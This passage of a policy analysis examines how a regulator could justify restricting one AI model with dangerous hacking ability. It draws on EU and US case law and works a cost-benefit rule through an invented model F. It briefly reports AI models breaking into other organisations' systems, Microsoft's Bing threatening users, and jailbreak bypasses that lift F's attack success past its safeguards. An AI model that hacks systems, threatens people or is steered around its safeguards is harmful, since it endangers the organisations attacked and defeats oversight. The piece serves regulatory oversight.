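The Commission gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office sent such requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their models broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient.

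Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers these incidents because they happened during testing. If the lawyers are right, the Commission may have no power over a dangerous model until its developer puts it on the market.

In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described an open letter that urged the EU to follow up its requests with evaluations, market removal and fines. The letter also called on the EU to check the figures providers report, including how much computing power they used. Without such checks, a company could avoid the presumption by understating its computing power.

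### How an EU court would review the decision

A provider can ask the General Court to annul a designation. It could probably also challenge a request to withdraw a model, since refusing can lead to a fine. On complex technical questions, EU judges look for a clear ("manifest") error in the Commission's assessment rather than substituting their own. They still check that the evidence is accurate and reliable, includes everything relevant, and can support the conclusion. So the Commission, like a US agency, would have to address E's science score, but it could still give the hacking score more weight if it explained why.

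The Commission must also state its reasons clearly enough for the provider to contest them and the court to review them. As in the US, its lawyers normally can't supply missing reasons later.

Proportionality requires a measure to be suitable for its purpose, no more burdensome than necessary, and not excessive compared with its benefit. A designation would usually pass this test more easily than a withdrawal, because the model stays on sale. Evidence about rival models matters most for withdrawal, because the provider could argue that attackers would switch to an equally useful model. The provider could also suggest a less drastic measure, such as identity checks for people who use the model for security work.

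EU law also forbids treating comparable cases differently without an objective reason. If another model had E's hacking scores and a similar number of users, the Commission would need to explain why it had designated only E. Under the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle*, precautionary measures should likewise be proportionate, non-discriminatory and coherent. A claim of unequal treatment is not easy to win, though, and the General Court (2024) rejected one from ByteDance.

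### Precaution and conjecture

A regulator may have to act before anyone can prove that a model will cause harm. The leading EU case on precaution is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*. In 1998 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, withdrew approval for virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers used to make animals grow faster. The Council feared that bacteria would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to people. Pfizer, the producer, objected to the risk assessment and the use of precaution, but the court rejected all its claims (UNEP, 2002).

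*Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the case law, quotes the limits the court set. The authorities did not need conclusive scientific evidence, but they could not rely on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". They had to assess both the likelihood and the seriousness of the harm.

A benchmark supplies only part of that assessment. E's 70% score shows that it can attack the test systems, but not how often criminals would use it or how well real defences would hold. The Commission would also need evidence on those points, even if incomplete. The weight of a company's statement that it "cannot rule out" a danger also depends on the evidence behind it. A court could weigh the preliminary tests behind OpenAI's statement about Astra, but a regulator that relied only on the trend behind the company's December 2025 warning would be much closer to conjecture.

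In *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (2002), the Court of First Instance allowed the Council to ban virginiamycin even though an EU scientific committee had seen no immediate risk from it. But an authority that departs from such advice has to give reasons of at least equal scientific quality. So if the scientific panel concluded that E posed no systemic risk, the Commission could still designate it, but would have to give the panel a serious technical answer.

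The antibiotic threatened human health, and it is uncertain how readily judges would apply the same reasoning to a model that finds software flaws. The Commission could point out that attacks on hospitals or water supplies also endanger health, and that protecting health and safety is one of the Act's purposes.

A lawsuit does not automatically suspend the Commission's decision. ByteDance asked for a suspension. The court refused in February 2024 but agreed to hear the case quickly, according to Macfarlanes' *First DMA ruling*, and the judgment still came eight months after ByteDance sued. Meanwhile ByteDance could keep running TikTok, just as E's provider could keep offering E after a designation. A provider that had to withdraw its model would need a suspension far more, and to get one it would have to show serious harm that a later victory could not repair.

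## What evidence should a regulator assemble before restricting one model?

Courts review a restriction after officials have imposed it. Beforehand, officials need their own way to judge whether the evidence is strong enough, and a simple rule is a good place to start. They should restrict a model if

*p* × *H* × *r* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, *H* is the expected harm if it does, and *r* is the share of that harm the restriction would prevent. *C* is the loss the restriction causes, including from attacks that defenders could have stopped with the model's help. With *s* and *q* as defined in the first section, *r* = 1 − *s* × *q*, so *r* falls when more attackers would switch to a rival or when the rival serves them better.

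If *p* is 0.3, *H* is 100 and *C* is 10, the restriction is worthwhile only if *r* is above one-third. If it would prevent all the harm, *r* is 1, and officials can expect to prevent 30 units of harm at a cost of 10. If rivals offer much the same ability and *r* is only 0.2, officials can expect to prevent 6 units at the same cost.

### How conflicting tests affect the rule

Tests that disagree about the model itself affect *p*. Suppose officials start out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model can build a certain kind of attack, and they have two tests. A model with the ability passes the first test 80% of the time, while a model without it passes 5% of the time, by cheating or because of a grading fault. The second test is cruder. Capable models fail it 40% of the time and incapable ones 95% of the time. If the model passes the first test, *p* rises to 64%, and if it then fails the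 second, *p* drops back to 43%. The two results contradict each other, but together they make the danger four times as likely as officials first thought. (This assumes that the tests go wrong independently. If both use the same faulty grader, the second result adds less.)

Tests that disagree about how the model compares with its rivals affect *r* instead. With *H* still at 100 and *C* at 10, the combinations look like this:

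| What the tests show | *p* | *r* | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has the ability, and so do its rivals | 0.9 | 0.05 | 4.5 |
| Tests disagree about the model, but its rivals clearly lack the ability | 0.3 | 0.7 | 21 |
| The model has the ability, but tests disagree about its rivals | 0.9 | 0.05 or 0.7 | 4.5 or 63 |

Only the second row justifies a restriction, even though its evidence of danger is much weaker than the first row's. In the third row, officials should test the rival models, because more tests of the restricted model would waste time.

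Officials also have to estimate *r* on the assumption that the model has the ability. The UK's AI Security Institute thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress, so if one leading model has it, the others probably do too. If officials instead estimate *r* from today's uncertain evidence about rival models and then multiply it by *p*, they will overstate what the restriction can achieve.

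### What the rule leaves out

The least certain number is usually *H*. Suppose there is a 90% chance that *H* is 10 and a 10% chance that it is 1,000, with *p* at 0.3 and *r* at 1. The average *H* is 109, so the restriction prevents about 33 units of harm on average and easily passes. But there is a 90% chance that it prevents only 3 units and fails. The decision depends almost entirely on the unlikely scenario in which *H* is 1,000, and no benchmark score can show whether officials have estimated its probability correctly. Ideally, officials would estimate *H* from a combination of test results, usage data, incident reports and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something harmful. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists how to combine these kinds of evidence as an unsolved problem.

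*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no major regulatory framework has defined "acceptable risk" in measurable terms or explained how to check that a company meets the definition. Officials must therefore choose the values that go into *H* and *C* themselves. They should record these values before seeing the test results, since it is easy to find a value of *H* that supports a decision they have already made.

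The rule also applies to one model at a time. It gives the same result for a rival with the same numbers, but it doesn't require officials to do the calculation for that rival. Nor does it account for delay, although evidence takes weeks to collect and attackers may act sooner.

### Proof of harm or precaution

People who want evidence first reasonably worry that officials who can act on guesses can restrict anything. A restriction's burdens are immediate and fairly certain, while the harm it is meant to prevent may be a guess. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues against this view but quotes several people who hold it. The investor Martin Casado wanted governments to keep to existing rules until they "understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". Seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, wanted a high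 standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies. In 2026, a commentary on Lawfare, a website about law and security, also warned against premature action. It cited Anthropic's chief executive, who had complained about people who "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them".

Casper and his co-authors reply that waiting for proof favours inaction, because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are hard to measure, and there is no data on disasters that have never happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times without an accident before it exploded in 1986. At the 95% confidence level, nine safe flights are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28%. The paper also compares recent calls for more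 evidence about AI with testimony to Congress in 1965, when a cancer doctor opposed acting on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts modelling, simulations and comparisons with past technologies as evidence, as well as observed harms. If a model can shut down a realistic copy of a hospital's network, a regulator doesn't have to wait for the same thing to happen to a real hospital.

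The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may produce useless or harmful policies, but waiting may leave society exposed. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends adaptive risk management, which treats different kinds of risk differently and favours rules that would still work if AI developed in unexpected ways.

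Casado's position amounts to setting *r* to zero in the rule until someone measures it. But an unmeasured *r* could be anything from 0 to 1, and waiting helps only if somebody is collecting the missing evidence, which is the best point in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. The paper distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to register a model or report incidents. Ignorance is a good reason to adopt process rules, because they produce information and cost little. The paper concedes that ignorance can also be a legitimate reason to delay substantive rules, though not always a decisive one.

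A ban on one model is plainly a substantive regulation, so Casper and colleagues offer less support for restricting one model on thin evidence than their title suggests. Their position is close to that of Bommasani and his co-authors, who also wanted registration, testing and incident reports. The remaining dispute is over whether a government may ever act before it has the evidence, which depends mostly on whether the harm would be reversible.

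Process rules would also give a regulator much of the evidence it lacks when it considers restricting a single model. The paper's list includes independent third-party assessments and a power for courts to compare a developer's safety documents with those of its peers. If every leading developer had to submit the same tests, officials would already have the rivals' results when one model alarmed them. Developers may object to the work, and Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, argue that tests should provide meaningful information about risk without an excessive burden. That is a reason to ask for a few good, comparable tests rather than everything a laboratory has.

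### Benzene, leaded petrol and foam insulation

US regulators faced similar disputes over dangerous products half a century ago. The statutes involved don't cover AI models, but judges had to decide how much uncertainty an agency could act on.

Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had little evidence that 10 parts per million was dangerous. One study had found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, when 0.2 would be expected, but the researchers didn't consider this to be proof because the three had probably worked with other harmful chemicals. OSHA replied that it could not rule benzene out as the cause. It also assumed that any exposure carries some risk, and left it to the industry to prove otherwise.

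The Supreme Court rejected OSHA's new limit in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*. Justice Stevens (1980) wrote that OSHA first had to find a "significant" risk, and that it had the burden of showing such a risk was at least more likely than not. Only three of the nine justices joined the passage on the burden of proof, but manufacturers soon quoted it against other regulators.

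This standard is less demanding than it sounds, because a regulator has to show that a significant risk more likely than not exists, without having to show that harm is more likely than not. Stevens suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death from a glass of water is clearly insignificant, while a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from breathing petrol fumes. OSHA could also make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. So a 30% chance that a model has a catastrophic ability could easily be a significant risk, provided there is decent evidence for the 30%. If the only evidence were a company's statement that it "cannot rule out" the ability, the regulator would be in much the same position as OSHA.

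The case about leaded petrol went the other way. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) control fuel additives that "will endanger" public health, and the agency ordered refiners to reduce lead over five years. A panel of three judges struck the order down as arbitrary in a ruling summarised in Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), because they thought the law required proof of a measurable health hazard from petrol fumes. The full court upheld the order on the same evidence, by five votes to four, in the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The majority read "endanger" as referring to risk, which combines probability and severity (*p* × *H* in the decision rule), so a small chance of great harm can be enough.

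The majority let the EPA rely on disputed studies, trends and projections, but not on "hunches or wild guesses". The agency had earned some of that trust by publishing three reviews of the science, taking public comments after the first two, and discussing the studies that went against it. It also chose a gradual reduction instead of a ban.

Two other parts of the ruling bear on AI models. Before banning an additive outright, the EPA had to find that its replacement would not be equally or more dangerous. A similar duty for AI would force officials to estimate *r*, since they would have to work out which models people would use instead. The court also rejected the argument that lead from petrol had to be dangerous on its own before the EPA could regulate it. People absorb lead from food, paint and air, and the EPA could act on the source that was easiest to control.

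The same argument is weaker for the first section's four equally capable models, even if all four add to the risk of hacking and A is the easiest to restrict. An attacker who loses A can switch to B, whereas a child who breathes in less lead doesn't eat more paint to make up for it.

The third case is the closest to a model-specific restriction because it concerned a ban on a product. In 1982 the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned a foam insulation that released formaldehyde gas into homes. The commission voted 4 to 1 for the ban and allowed manufacturers to apply for exemptions (CPSC, 1982). Although it had investigated for six years, a federal appeals court struck down the ban a year later.

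In *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), Judge Clark found that the commission had the wrong data for its precise estimate of risk. It had gas measurements from 1,164 insulated homes, but residents of 827 of them had already complained. Many of the highest readings came from faulty installation, which a product standard could have prevented. For cancer, the commission relied on one experiment in which 103 of 240 rats developed tumours after breathing about 180 times the average level in insulated homes. From this it calculated an added cancer risk of between zero and 51 in a million, with no most likely value in that range.

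Clark was a little harsh about the rat evidence. He objected that 20 more or fewer tumours would have changed the estimate drastically, but chance alone would usually move the total by no more than about 15. Extrapolating from very high doses to very low ones was the bigger problem. He was fairer about the industry's evidence. Eleven studies of about 10,000 workers had found no significant increase in cancer, and he accepted that they were too small to detect a risk of 1 in 20,000.

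An agency can be right about a danger and still lose in court. The CPSC asked for a rehearing, saying the court had made significant errors. According to the CPSC's *Ban On UFFI Lifted*, the ban ended when the Solicitor General decided not to appeal, although he said he didn't disagree with its merits. The CPSC (1983) still considered the foam hazardous and told its staff to monitor sales and complaints.

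A jailbreak report, such as Amazon's on Fable 5, is rather like a complaint from one of those homes. It shows that there is a problem, but the regulator needs a representative set of tasks to find out how serious it is. The regulator also needs a central estimate with a range, because a judge can't weigh "up to 60% of attacks succeed" against the cost. Clark did examine the evidence more closely than some courts would, because he thought Congress had asked for a "harder look" at this agency's rules.

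### A record for an invented model

Suppose a regulator is worried about model F, which its developer sells but nobody can download. It has compared F with five rivals:

| Benchmark | Model F | Best rival | F's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks: build a working attack on each of 200 known flaws in server software | 58% | 47% | First |
| Flaw-finding: find the hidden flaw in each of 100 programs | 66% | 70% | Third |
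| Knowledge: answer 1,000 questions about security | 81% | 88% | Fifth |

The regulator should begin with the claim it wants to prove, for example that F can build working attacks on the server software that hospitals use, and does so more reliably than any other model on sale. The first half of this claim concerns *p* and the second half *r*. It would be a mistake to claim that F is the most dangerous model, since two of the three rankings seem to contradict that.

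The attack benchmark is closest to the harm, but the regulator has to show that it didn't choose it because F ranked first. If six models were equally good, each would have a 42% chance of ranking first on at least one of three independent benchmarks. The regulator can address this concern by naming the decisive benchmark in advance or by repeating it with new tasks. It should also run a complete attack on a simulated hospital network, because a real attacker has to get into the network, move through it and avoid detection.

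The regulator needs to put as much effort into testing the rival models as into testing F. In its first round of tests, it spent two weeks adapting its software to F and used the same set-up for the other models. The best rival, model G, built attacks for only 35% of the flaws. After the regulator spent two weeks adapting the software to G, G's score rose to 47%, and F's lead shrank from 23 points to 11.

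These scores also reflect equal efforts to get past each model's safeguards. With its safeguards working, F built attacks for only 3% of the flaws, so the case for restricting it depends on a bypass. If the developer can block that bypass, and outside testers can't find another within an agreed time, the regulator has no good reason to take the product off the market. If the regulator still worries that someone will steal the model, it should ask for better protection against theft.

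The regulator also needs error ranges. F solved 40 tasks that G failed, and G solved 18 that F failed, so the 95% interval for F's 11-point lead is about 4 to 18 points. F is probably better than G at these tasks, but the difference may be small.

The regulator then has to address the two contrary results. On the flaw-finding test, a 4-point gap over 100 programs could be luck. More importantly, attackers can find a flaw with one model and exploit it with another, so F's third place is weak evidence against restricting it. The 7-point gap on the knowledge test is too large to be luck, but that test measures only recall of security facts. There may also be a result the regulator can't discount. If F completed the hospital attack in four of ten attempts and G in two, the regulator should record that the most realistic test doesn't clearly separate them.

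The regulator sets *p* at 0.9 instead of 1 because the benchmark uses known flaws and real hospitals have defences. *H* is still 100 and *C* is 10. If G is 47/58 as useful as F, and 95% of attackers would switch, *r* is 0.23 and the restriction prevents about 21 units of harm. Over the range of possible leads, it prevents between about 10 and 31 units. The restriction therefore probably passes, but at the bottom of the range the harm prevented only equals *C*, even though F is clearly in first place. Treating a ratio of scores as a ratio of usefulness is crude, and the regulator should say so.

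The rule compares the restriction only with doing nothing, so a restriction that passes may still be worse than an alternative. Suppose identity checks on customers who do security work would prevent two-thirds as much harm as the ban and cost 2. The ban's net benefit is 20.7 − 10, or 10.7, and that of the checks is 13.8 − 2, or 11.8. On these figures the regulator should choose the checks, and a court would expect it to explain any decision not to.

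Before it decides, the regulator should send F's developer the evidence and allow time for a reply, as *Hesai* suggests. It should also ask others for evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) found that in public comments on federal AI policy, universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law than other commenters. F's competitors may have useful test results, but they should declare that they would gain customers if F disappeared.

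Finally, the restriction needs an expiry date. Downloadable models have recently taken six or seven months to match the leading closed models on cybersecurity. Once anyone can download a model as good as F, *r* falls to about 0.05 and the harm the restriction prevents is worth less than half of what the restriction costs. Six months is a sensible limit, and the regulator should renew the restriction only if new tests show that F is still ahead of downloadable models.

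### A 30-day order or a lasting restriction

This record would take months to assemble. Officials can issue an emergency order with less evidence if they collect the remainder while the order is in force.

To see why, return to the opening example, with *p* at 0.3, *H* at 100 and *C* at 10. Officials think *r* is equally likely to be 1 or 0.2, and a month of testing would settle it. If the harm and the cost both build up evenly over a year, these are the average net benefits:

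| Policy | Net benefit over the year |
|---|---|
| Restrict for the whole year without testing | 8.0 |
| Test for a month, then restrict if *r* is 1 | 9.2 |
| Restrict and test at once, then lift the order if *r* is 0.2 | 9.8 |

The emergency order comes out best, but it beats testing first by less than one unit. The harm from suddenly interrupting customers' work could easily outweigh that advantage. The advantage grows to 2 units if the tests take three months, and it could be far larger if attackers are likely to strike in the next few weeks. It disappears if officials keep the order in force after the test results fail to support it.

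*The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) makes a related point in more general terms. Each decision needs its own level of confidence, and officials who fall short of it can gather more evidence, postpone the decision or use other safeguards in the meantime. A temporary order needs less confidence than a permanent one because a mistake costs less. The two records might differ like this:

| | 30-day emergency order | Lasting restriction |
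|---|---|---|
| Claim | Someone could use F for a particular attack within weeks | F has the ability and a clear advantage over named rivals |
| Evidence of ability | One success that a second team has reproduced | Full results on several tests, with new tasks |
| Rivals | The same attack tried on the two or three best, including one that anyone can download | All the leading models, with equal effort |
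| Uncertainty | A rough range and a list of what is missing | Error ranges and the result of every attempt |
| Contrary results | A short answer to those officials already know about | A full answer to every relevant one |
| Safeguards and milder measures | Whether the developer can block the attack in time | Tests of the fix, and a comparison of costs and benefits |
| Notice | A day or more, unless the warning itself would cause harm | The evidence in advance and several weeks to reply |
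| Expiry | 30 days, with no renewal on the same evidence | Six months, with new tests before any renewal |

Even the short version of the evidence includes test results for rival models. This is realistic because Anthropic published its comparison of other models on Amazon's tasks 18 days after the June order. A government that had already prepared its tests could probably run the comparison faster.

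The benzene case also shows a risk of emergency orders. OSHA first tried to impose the limit of 1 part per million as an emergency standard in 1977, after an interim study found at least five times the normal rate of leukaemia at two factories. The report on the study wrongly suggested that exposures there had generally been below 15 parts per million. A court blocked the standard two days before it was due to start, and OSHA later acknowledged that the study didn't show what OSHA had thought. But by then it had proposed almost the same standard as a permanent rule and asked for comments on whether companies could meet the limit, not on whether the old limit was dangerous. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by treating the emergency finding as settled and using the 30 days only to draft the details of a permanent ban. A different team should review the evidence before the regulator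 imposes any lasting restriction.

### When to restrict every model above a line

Sometimes strong evidence supports restricting a group of models even though restricting any one of them alone would fail the rule. Suppose four equally capable models are on sale and attackers do 100 units of harm with them, 25 with each. If officials restrict one and 95% of its attackers switch to the others, the restriction prevents only 1.25 units of harm and does 10 units of its own. If officials restrict all four and the same share of attackers switch to older models that are 30% as useful, the restriction prevents about 71 units. It would do more than four times as much harm as restricting one model, because defenders would also lose their best tools, but it would be worthwhile even if that harm reached 50 units.

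This works only if officials can enforce restrictions on all four models. If anyone can download one of them, copies will remain available despite any order, and restricting the other three would prevent less than 4 units of harm.

Officials also have to decide where to set the threshold for restriction. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks. That definition is sensible for choosing which companies to audit, but a threshold for hacking ability should depend on a hacking test. The same paper cites training compute as an example of a proxy that went wrong. Casper and colleagues still defend compute thresholds for process rules, where the worst result of a mistake is some unnecessary paperwork. A regulator could use compute to decide which models to test and the test results to decide which ones to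 restrict.

For models that anyone can download, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the most intensive testing, with outside audits, if the model is ahead of the best closed models, standard tests if it is level with them, and lighter checks if it is well behind.

A rule for a group of products will sometimes cover one that is safer than the rest. One maker of foam insulation argued that its version was safer than the others and should be exempt from the ban, though Clark never had to decide whether it should be. An AI rule could likewise exempt a model whose safeguards had withstood a set amount of outside testing. That would give developers a reason to improve their safeguards, whereas a rule based only on ability would treat the best-protected and worst-protected models alike.

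If model F is the only one above the threshold today, a rule for every model above it would at first affect only F. If F's developer asked what would happen to model G, the regulator could answer that the same restriction would apply as soon as G crossed the threshold.
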